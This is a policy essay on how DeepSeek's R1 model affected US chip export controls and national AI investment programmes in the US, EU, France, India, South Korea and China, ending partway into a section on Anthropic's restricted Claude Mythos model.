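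DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022 and spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's newer Hopper generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That estimate relies on anonymous sources. If it is right, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4 percent of the companies' Hopper chips.

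DeepSeek looks efficient even in a fair comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1, which was of similar or lower quality, took 30.8 million GPU hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3. But Llama was expensive for its time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train nine to twelve months earlier and was still better than V3 at some important tasks.

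Amodei argued that V3 was no cheaper than anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3's lower quality compared with the American models accounted for another factor of two. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier. If Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, V3 should have cost $5 million. These inputs are one competitor's rough guesses, and he did not disclose Sonnet's actual cost, but CSIS reached the same view from public trends. Both concluded that what was new was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

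### The week of 27 January

On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". By the next day DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent on the 27th, because investors reasoned that companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed fewer. President Trump told House Republicans that day that the release should be "a wake-up call for our industries". He added that cheaper AI was a good thing, since American companies could use the method too.

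Almost everything that frightened investors that week was already known. V3 and its cost had been public since late December, and Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and deserved the attention. R1 drew a stronger reaction than V3, much as Sputnik had drawn a stronger reaction than the Soviet missile announcement in 1957. Few people read technical reports, but millions could put R1 on their phones. Amodei suspected that R1 also drew attention because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 had hidden.

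The investors' conclusion was wrong, at least for the next two years. CSIS reports that the price of renting H100 chips rose after the release as customers tried DeepSeek's models, and that the biggest data-centre companies soon announced record spending on chips. Nvidia's shares recovered within weeks and reached their highest price in October 2026. When AI gets cheaper, customers find more uses for it, and developers spend the savings on training better models.

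### Chips that were legal when DeepSeek bought them

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that exists because of the export controls. The rules of October 2022 banned chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits, according to CSIS. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses that let it switch off faulty parts. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections without reducing their processing power, then sold them to China as A800s. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the newer H100 and needed only minor redesign.

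Former officials told CSIS that the government understood its mistake by December 2022. The government did not correct it until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in 2023, though not all of those sales were for AI.

| Nvidia chip | When companies could legally sell it to China | Link to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | until October 2022 | early experiments for R1 |
| H100 | never | US officials allege that DeepSeek has them |
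| H800 | until October 2023 | training of V3 and R1 |
| H20 | until April 2025, and again from that summer | part of its reported fleet |
| H200 | with a licence, from January 2026 | too late for R1 |

The Nature paper was the first in which DeepSeek admitted to owning A100s. American officials made the more serious allegation in June 2025, when they told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained since the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to a Reuters report on CTV News. Nvidia later confirmed to The Decoder that it had delivered those chips before the ban. SemiAnalysis also thought that DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s.

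V3's design is good evidence for DeepSeek's claim that it trained the model on H800s. Much of the engineering works around the H800's slow connections between chips, and that effort would have been wasted on H100s. But the design can't rule out that DeepSeek had smuggled chips for its other work.

OpenAI raised a different suspicion on 29 January, when it said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models, meaning that DeepSeek had collected their answers and trained on them. CSIS finds the evidence strong because early DeepSeek models often told users that they were ChatGPT. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because by 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 was trained on web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models. A model could learn to call itself ChatGPT from such pages without any deliberate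 copying.

DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out that it had, but he said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other laboratories had repeated the method and got very good results without such examples. The accusation of copying matters for chip policy because a country that can copy a model by training on its answers needs less compute to catch up.

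### Opposite lessons

Critics said the controls had failed to hold China back, or had even helped it. Angela Zhang, an American law professor, argued that by limiting China's access to chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". Chinese state media celebrated a breakthrough against American restrictions. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues more modestly that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop a country from improving its models.

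The modest version is hard to dispute, but few supporters of the controls had promised to stop Chinese AI altogether. Zhang's version is partly right, since engineers who have only H800s will look for ways around the slow connections between chips. CSIS answers that American laboratories were pursuing efficiency just as hard, because greater efficiency lets them build better models, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with fast computing before the US restricted its chips. If scarcity had made DeepSeek unusually inventive, its costs should have fallen faster than the industry's, but Amodei estimates that they didn't.

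Defenders said that the controls had come late and had a loophole that let DeepSeek buy its H800s, so R1 was little evidence of how well the stricter rules of October 2023 worked. They could also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Liang has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. After R1's release, a surge of new users was followed by outages, and DeepSeek had to stop accepting sign-ups. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a chip shortage is a much more likely cause.

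Liang's remark is good evidence that the controls made his work harder. He had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but founders don't usually advertise their company's weaknesses, and he spoke before the dispute over R1 began. The remark is much weaker evidence that the controls would keep China behind, since DeepSeek released V3 five months later. The defenders' argument about timing also has a weakness, because if they can attribute any Chinese success to the previous year's loopholes, no success will ever count against the policy.

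The two sides' underlying disagreement was about whether the controls were meant to preserve the American lead in AI or to deny China dangerous capabilities. As a hypothetical example, suppose American developers have 100,000 chips, Chinese developers have 10,000, and a discovery makes every chip twice as useful. The Americans still have ten times as much effective compute, so a policy meant to preserve their lead works as well as before. But if a dangerous military use of AI had required 15,000 of the old chips, the discovery puts it within China's reach, and a policy meant to deny China that capability has failed. DeepSeek's efficiency likewise made denial harder but had little effect on the lead. Amodei, who called the controls "even more existentially important" after R1, was arguing about the lead. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips, and he wanted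 only the United States and its allies to have that many.

### What has happened to Chinese models and chips

If the controls work with a delay, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind as their stock of H800s aged and American companies built larger clusters. Amodei expected the gap in computing power to grow greatly with the next generation of chips, and CSIS thought most of the policy's effect still lay ahead. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only some months behind the best American ones, which favours the critics.

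But this is a poor test, because Chinese developers kept getting American chips. According to CSIS, large smuggling operations were under way by early 2024, and reporters found eight networks that each claimed deals worth more than $100 million. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but only 2 percent by delivery address. Other Chinese companies legally rented chips in South-East Asian data centres.

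Chip smuggling may have been far more extensive than defenders of the controls expected. SemiAnalysis now says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), an automated summary of the firm's work. Each chip draws between one and two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the figure implies roughly a million chips. In January 2025 Amodei had written that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. The estimate is second-hand and may well be wrong, but if even half that many chips arrived, the past two years show what the American government has been able to enforce but little about what tight controls would do.

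There is also evidence that a lack of compute still holds Chinese developers back. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote in its report on a later model, V3.2, that the model had less world knowledge than the leading American models because it was trained with less compute. Earlier that year the company reportedly tried to train a successor to R1 on chips from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, and returned to Nvidia chips after repeated technical failures.

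China's leaders wanted their own chips long before R1. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was less worried about American controls than before, and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards a target of over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. CSIS took the forecast seriously but expected Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, to be stuck for many years with a production technology that Nvidia's supplier had already moved beyond, because they can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. CSIS thinks the controls can succeed only if Washington prevents large-scale smuggling and stops Huawei and SMIC from offering a workable alternative. Even then, it expects the controls to slow China rather than stop it.

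The controls may be helping Huawei find customers. Castellano (2026), writing for investors in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that they guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market, which subsidies never could. But a guaranteed market doesn't ensure good chips, and Chinese companies' purchases suggest that local chips are not yet enough. In the third quarter of 2026, these companies bought $2.4 billion of older Nvidia chips under licence, even though their government had been urging them to buy Chinese ones.

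### The rules from October 2023 to December 2026

In October 2023, before almost anyone in Washington had heard of DeepSeek, the US tightened its chip export controls to end sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much less processing power but plenty of fast memory, making it poor for training models but good for running them.

The outgoing Biden administration issued the broadest rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release. It would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world, with countries sorted into tiers. R1 did not stop Trump's Commerce Department from announcing in May that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes this decision to protests from industry and partner countries.

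The restriction on the H20 is the measure R1 most plausibly caused. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, complained that DeepSeek had got round the controls to build its model on Nvidia chips, and said this had to end. Members of Congress from both parties cited DeepSeek when they asked the administration to ban the H20, and Amodei also asked for a ban. In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. It said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and didn't name DeepSeek. Officials had reportedly discussed such a restriction under Biden, so R1 may only have brought it forward.

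The ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China lasted about three months. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration reversed itself in July and assured Nvidia that sales could resume. Lutnick tied the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also said that Washington should sell China enough chips to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been making a similar argument. In August the US government asked for 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security risks. Their objections also served the interests of Chinese chipmakers.

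President Trump went further in December 2025, after a summit with Xi in South Korea. He announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, which he called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, began to consider applications for such chips case by case. Trump justified the sales mainly by saying they would benefit American jobs and taxpayers. The H200 is a better chip than the H800 that DeepSeek had used, so it was odd to allow its sale if officials had concluded from R1 that the H800 was already too good to sell.

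The United States reversed course in November 2026 and tightened its controls. A new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have until February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

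The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 or H800 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of either chip. A Chinese company could still rent a cluster abroad like the 512 chips DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1, but the data centre's supplier would need a licence for a cluster like the 2,048 chips that trained V3.

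BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to close a loophole and did not mention DeepSeek. It also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The immediate cause was probably a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Huang had resigned the week before under scrutiny for his ties to its former head. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The House had already passed a bill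 to control remote access.

As of early December 2026, the United States still bans sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. It permits some sales of the H200, but Nvidia has stopped shipping chips of that generation there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated after 11 days, testified to a Senate committee about smuggling on 3 December. Nvidia had promised that week to make companies that rent out its chips verify who and where their users are, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). The Senate is considering bills that would track chips after sale and let Congress review licences for exports to China.

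### A change of arguments more than of direction

R1 does not appear to have settled the argument in Washington. Chip policy tightened in April 2025, loosened in May, July and December, and tightened again in November 2026. Trade talks, lobbying by Nvidia and foreign governments, and finally Megaspeed explain the timing of these changes better than anything DeepSeek did. The government gave up even the H20 restriction, the most likely direct effect of R1, as soon as it wanted something else from China.

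R1 changed the arguments on both sides of the debate. Before January 2025, supporters of the controls could say that China was clearly behind and that the policy was keeping it there. Afterwards they had to explain why a Chinese laboratory was so close, and most responded by asking for stricter rules. Nvidia and its allies also gained a stronger argument, because if China could build good models with weaker chips, refusing to sell it better ones might cost American companies revenue and add little security. Each side had already wanted what it asked for after R1. In Kingdon's terms, R1 may have opened a policy window, but the two sides used it to promote opposite proposals.

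## DeepSeek-R1 and state investment in AI

In the three weeks after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, American companies, the French president and the European Commission announced AI investments with a face value of more than $800 billion. Governments were supplying very little of the money, and the largest plan was at least ten months old, although some news reports presented the spending as a response to DeepSeek. R1 had a clearer effect on smaller programmes in India and South Korea, where officials took it as proof that their countries could still build competitive models.

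### Stargate and the American plans

OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate Project at the White House on 21 January, a day after R1's release and six days before Nvidia's shares fell. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion. The first funders were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government. President Trump hosted the event and promised to help with electricity supply, but his government contributed no money.

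Construction had already begun in Texas by then. *Microsoft and OpenAI Plot $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer* (Gardizy and Efrati, 2024) had described an earlier version of the plan in March 2024. The partners and the sum changed over the next ten months, but R1 came too late to explain either change. R1 was also a poor argument for Stargate, because if the investors who sold Nvidia shares had been right that demand for chips would fall, a $500 billion building programme would have been a waste.

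Stargate is going ahead, though it is far from finished. Thomas (2026) reports in the Cleanview newsletter that construction of one Texas campus is well under way and that the state has approved 620 gas engines to power it. In July 2026, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), summarising an American trade publication, said the project faced serious risks and its backers still had to prove they could build it at the promised size.

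The federal government's own AI plan also started before the alarm over R1. On 23 January, four days before the market fell and he called R1 a wake-up call, Trump signed an order that gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. An essay from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, nevertheless lists the order among the signs that DeepSeek had made politicians take technological leadership more seriously. The essay also quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who said that R1 made the repeal of President Biden's AI order more important. Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision his side had already made, since Trump had repealed the order on the day of R1's release and Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform.

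The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, almost exactly on schedule. It contains more than 90 recommendations, including removing regulations that slow AI development, speeding up permits for data centres and power lines, and selling American AI systems to allies. Its introduction frames AI as a race that the United States must win "just like we won the space race". The plan has no budget of its own and doesn't name DeepSeek.

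Companies brought up DeepSeek while officials were writing the plan. OpenAI told the White House in March that R1 showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. R1 most plausibly influenced the recommendation to encourage open models, which anyone can download and modify. According to the plan, these models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards. A year earlier, Biden's Commerce Department had concluded only that there was not yet enough evidence to restrict them. In between, R1 had shown that developers worldwide would adopt a good Chinese model if it was free.

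The Genesis Mission is the American programme that most resembles the science projects that followed Sputnik. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers could train AI models on them. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. R1 may have helped the mission win support, but the department had proposed something similar, under the name FASST, in July 2024, six months before R1's release. Two senators had also introduced a bill to give FASST $2.4 billion a year for five years. Trump's order came with no new appropriation. The department assigned about $320 million to related work that December, less than a seventh of the yearly sum in the bill.

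### France and the European gigafactories

The next announcements came at a summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the successor to the Bletchley meeting of 2023. Governments had started to shift their focus from safety to investment before R1's release, and the French organisers had already named their meeting the AI Action Summit. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), the head of the European Commission said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that this one was "focused on action".

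President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, mostly for data centres. The largest pledge, of €30–50 billion, came from the United Arab Emirates, and the Canadian investor Brookfield promised €20 billion. Macron called the total France's equivalent of Stargate, allowing for the difference in size between France and the United States. Investors do not usually arrange deals this large in the three weeks that separated R1's release from the announcement, so R1 probably prompted few of them.

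R1 was still useful to the hosts. In The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap* (2025), a French official who helped organise the summit complained that some companies wanted people to believe it was "game over" for everyone else, and said the recent news from China proved them wrong.

The next day, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" a larger sum, €200 billion. Companies had pledged €150 billion of this, and Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025) reports that the European funds would "top up" these pledges. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the total included a new €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large data centres where European developers could train the most advanced models.

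The EU had been building up to the investments for some time, though Euronews (2025) presented them as following the release of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's chatbot. A Commission release, *Commission sets course for Europe’s AI leadership*, shows that EU law had allowed smaller "AI factories", attached to public supercomputers, since July 2024. The EU chose the first seven that December, six weeks before R1. It then mentioned gigafactories in its Competitiveness Compass, an economic strategy dated 29 January 2025 (European Commission, *Digital initiatives under the Competitiveness Compass*, 2025).

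The Compass came out nine days after R1 and eight days after Stargate. Either could have persuaded officials to expand an existing programme tenfold. Stargate seems the likelier model, because a gigafactory would hold around 100,000 chips, while DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000. The EU could have imitated DeepSeek with the AI factories it already had. Wójtowicz, in *European Commission Announces Action Plan for an “AI Continent”*, also identifies an American cause. She traces the broader plan of April 2025 to von der Leyen's programme of July 2024 and to a report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, and names Trump's presidency as the immediate reason for its timing.

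The public share of the gigafactory money has since shrunk. The EU did not ask for bids until 30 July 2026. *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission now expects to contribute about €5 billion, national governments another €5 billion and private investors €20 billion. The Commission can commit only €1 billion under its current budget, a twentieth of the fund von der Leyen announced and half a percent of the €200 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the post-2027 budget, which member states are still negotiating.

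Even the firm €1 billion will not fund construction. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by the European non-profit Open Future, explains that the EU and the member states are promising to buy computing time once a site is running. The EU's purchases are capped at 17 percent of the cost of the site's computing equipment. Investors therefore have to finance construction themselves, with the promise of one reliable customer. The Commission expects the first sites to open in mid-2028, so most of the public money can't be spent before then.

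The EU hasn't chosen any sites yet. Bids were first due on 12 November 2026, but the Commission had received none by October and moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large contracts tend to wait until the end. A second, more significant delay came because some governments had not finished approving their share of the money. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for one of the two lots until 4 February 2027. Companies are still interested. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia and the telecoms company Telia joined three other firms in a bid in November.

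The finished sites would be large by European standards but not by American ones. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum as 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of three, or 600,000 in all. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a single Stargate campus will have computing power equal to 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2028. With 600,000 chips, the seven European sites together would match that campus only if each chip had the computing power of eight or nine H100s.

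The programme may not make Europe much less dependent on the United States either. Most of the chips will come from American designers, and Open Future points out that the rules let big American cloud companies become the sites' main early customers, with a partial exemption from the sovereignty conditions. A Commission official told Bertuzzi that Europe also wants "to do some AI right now". That is a reasonable argument for buying American chips, but it doesn't justify calling the result sovereign.

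### India and South Korea

India's government responded to R1 by name. On 30 January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, invited companies to propose Indian foundation models and said the first could be ready in about ten months. He pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its model on about 2,000 chips, while India's national programme had already secured more than 18,000. The comparison flattered India because many users would share its chips, while DeepSeek's 2,000 were only those used for a single training run. The company reportedly owned tens of thousands more.

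The money came from the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet had approved in March 2024 and which already included support for Indian models. R1 therefore seems to have affected the programme's urgency and what officials thought it could achieve, but not its budget. In April 2025 the government chose a start-up, Sarvam, and gave it access to 4,096 H100 chips, twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026, three months after Vaishnaw's target. Overall spending has been slow, with the government's revised estimates for the mission's first two budget years totalling only about a tenth of the 103.7 billion rupees the cabinet approved.

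South Korea is the best example of R1 leading to new public spending. Politicians there spoke of a "DeepSeek shock", as they had of an "AlphaGo shock" nine years earlier. In February 2025 the government said it would obtain 10,000 advanced AI chips within the year and support a competition to build a world-class Korean language model. In May parliament passed a supplementary budget with about 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) for chips. By the end of the summer, officials had contracted cloud companies to buy them.

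South Korea had already planned a national AI computing centre in September 2024, so R1 enlarged and sped up an existing policy. The government also needed the supplementary budget to pay for wildfire relief and help exporters hit by American tariffs, so AI officials were lucky that a spending bill was already on its way. Still, they got new money within four months of R1, and the programme survived a change of government in June. That August the new government picked five teams for the model competition, planning to drop the weakest in stages.

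### A success at home

R1 was China's own success, so it could not be a Sputnik moment there. It gave the Chinese government a company to celebrate and something to protect.

Chinese leaders noticed DeepSeek before foreign investors did. On the day of R1's release, Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting about the government's annual work report. On 17 February President Xi Jinping met a larger group of private business leaders, including Liang, Huawei's Ren Zhengfei and Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, who had largely withdrawn from public life after criticising regulators in 2020. Xi had last held such a meeting in 2018. R1 probably helped Liang get invited, but the meeting had a wider purpose. The economy was weak, private companies were wary after years of crackdowns, and since the previous autumn legislators had been working on a law to reassure them.

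Much of the new finance was also being prepared before R1's release. A state-backed AI investment fund with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) was registered on 17 January, three days earlier. Within days of the release, the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan in loans and other finance over five years to companies in the AI supply chain, a plan too large to have been put together in a week. In March the government's main planning agency announced a venture capital fund that it hoped would attract another 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI, quantum technology and hydrogen. That fund could have been a reaction to R1, but like the earlier guidance funds, it depended mostly on outside money.

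The reported travel limits are more closely connected to R1. The Wall Street Journal reported around the start of March that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Two weeks later The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand over their passports. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are plausible, because a government has more reason to stop its engineers travelling if it thinks they have secrets worth stealing than if it thinks they are behind. The Soviet Union similarly kept Korolev's name from the public until he died in 1966.

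The main policy document of the year was about using AI, not about building a better R1. Premier Li had introduced the phrase "AI Plus" in March 2024, ten months before R1. In August 2025 the State Council published detailed instructions, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated. They cover six fields:

- science and technology
- industry, including farming and services
- consumer products and services
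- education, work and health
- government
- international cooperation

The document's targets are for the use of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to be an "intelligent society" by 2035. It does not explain what the percentages measure. Geopolitechs takes the 2027 target to mean 70 percent of people, while Synced's *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”* (2025) takes the 2030 target to cover nearly every industry and organisation as well as most individuals. If a new phone with an AI assistant counts as a smart device, officials may be able to meet the targets without changing much.

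AI Plus does not discuss AGI, but it calls for work on basic theory, new model designs and very large computing clusters, all of which an AGI developer would also want. The Five-Year Plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 also emphasizes spreading AI through industry and gives AGI very little space. *China's AI Strategy*, a 2025 essay by Di, a Renmin University professor who often talks to Chinese officials, compares the American approach to a Daoist's search for immortality and the Chinese one to a craftsman improving his skills. Rebecca Arcesati, a Germany-based analyst who introduces the translation, agrees that the leadership "so far" seems to prefer adoption.

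DeepSeek, China's most celebrated AI company, is an exception. Di names it as a company that followed the Americans into general-purpose AI, and Liang has said that his goal is AGI, which the state's main AI policy barely mentions. R1 was still very useful for AI Plus because it gave hospitals, companies and city governments a good model that they could run on their own machines. Many installed it within weeks, and the August document promises support for open-source developers. But R1's success didn't make the government any more interested in AGI, at least in its published policy.

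### The programmes compared

| Programme | First proposed | Announced | Do its documents or sponsors cite DeepSeek? | New public money | Spent by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (US) | by March 2024 | January 2025 | not in the announcement | none from the US government | billions, by investors |
| AI Action Plan (US) | January 2025 | July 2025 | not in the plan; a White House adviser did elsewhere | none of its own | no separate budget |
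| Genesis Mission (US) | July 2024, as FASST | November 2025 | not in the order | about $320 million at first | part of department spending |
| French pledges | before R1, in all likelihood | February 2025 | a summit official alluded to it | little; mostly private or foreign | mostly still to come |
| EU gigafactories | smaller version by July 2024 | February 2025 | not in the launch release | €1 billion firm from the EU, with national money to match | none on the sites |
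| Indian models | March 2024 | January 2025 | yes, the minister | none beyond the 2024 mission | about a tenth of the mission's budget by March 2026 |
| South Korean chips and models | September 2024 | February 2025 | yes, politicians | about $1 billion for chips in 2025 | most of the chip money |
| AI Plus (China) | March 2024 | August 2025 | not in the document | no sum given | no separate budget |

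Almost every programme had a version that predated R1, so R1 explains very little of their content. There is even less evidence that it led to new public spending. The announcements with the largest totals contained the least public money, and only South Korea's government quickly found a large new sum. The two governments whose politicians cited DeepSeek most directly were also not competing for first place.

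### Behind, or able to catch up

Americans and Indians drew different conclusions from R1. Americans saw it as evidence that a rival was close behind, but American companies had plenty of private money, so there was no obvious need for government funding. Politicians who wanted to respond could offer faster permits and fewer rules, which most of them had already wanted.

R1 mattered to smaller states mainly because of its cost. Many officials had assumed that only a few American companies could afford to train a leading model. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, had now trained one with weaker chips, and a medium-sized government could afford what it spent, even by a realistic estimate. Vaishnaw and the French summit official both interpreted R1 this way.

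Some invented numbers show why this can matter more than being behind. Suppose a national model would be worth 2,000 to a country, but would cost 1,000 to build and have a 20 percent chance of success. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 2,000 = 400, less than the cost, so the government declines. After R1, officials think the cost is 300 and the chance of success is 40 percent. The expected benefit is now 800, so they go ahead, even if they fear no rival.

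But R1 was also free to download, which weakens the case for building a rival. A national model is now worth only what it adds to a free one, perhaps better handling of local languages or the state's ability to keep improving it without foreign help. If that reduces its value from 2,000 to 600, the expected benefit falls to 240 and the project is again not worth funding. Vaishnaw planned to build an Indian model but also promised to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

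The cheapest way to catch up is to build on the leader's work, but this can conflict with the aim of independence. In January 2026 South Korea's government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from its national AI model competition. Naver had used components of a free model from China's Alibaba in its entry, and the judges ruled that the entry was not independent enough.

R1 was also used to argue for more spending. ECFR's *Deep pockets, DeepSeek, and the EU's digital drift*, a commentary from a European foreign policy think tank, urged Europe to "go big on industrial AI—or go home". A cheap model is an odd argument for spending a lot, unless the money goes into using AI rather than training it, and the EU's gigafactories are mainly an investment in training. If DeepSeek's methods keep spreading, European developers may need fewer chips to build a model as good as R1, but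 R1 fell behind the best American models within months. The low cost of catching up once is therefore a poor guide to what a government would have to keep spending to stay near the front.

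## Claude Mythos and government control over access to AI

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model it had decided not to release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another, in video software, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance and wrote working attacks for many of them.

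Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were meant to repair the flaws before attackers had anything similar. Two months later the US government imposed export controls on the model's successor, and customers around the world lost access to it overnight.

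### Danger and dependence

Mythos mostly showed governments the dangers of AI, whereas DeepSeek's R1 had shown them what a rival could build and at what cost. Like ChatGPT, Mythos came from an American company, so it was not a Sputnik moment for Washington.

Mythos also showed other governments that their access to AI could depend on a foreign company. Unlike R1, which anyone could download, Mythos could be used only with Anthropic's permission. Banks in Frankfurt ran much of the same software that American companies were now repairing, but they could not use Mythos to search it for flaws.

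Outside confirmation mattered because Anthropic was describing its own product. Britain's AI Security Institute published test results within six days. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it.

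Anthropic expected other developers to release similar models more widely within about 18 months, but according to Farrell, OpenAI announced a comparable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, the following week, with much looser limits on who could use it. OpenAI's announcement made the danger more pressing but did little for countries worried about dependence, since both companies were American.

### Who got access in April

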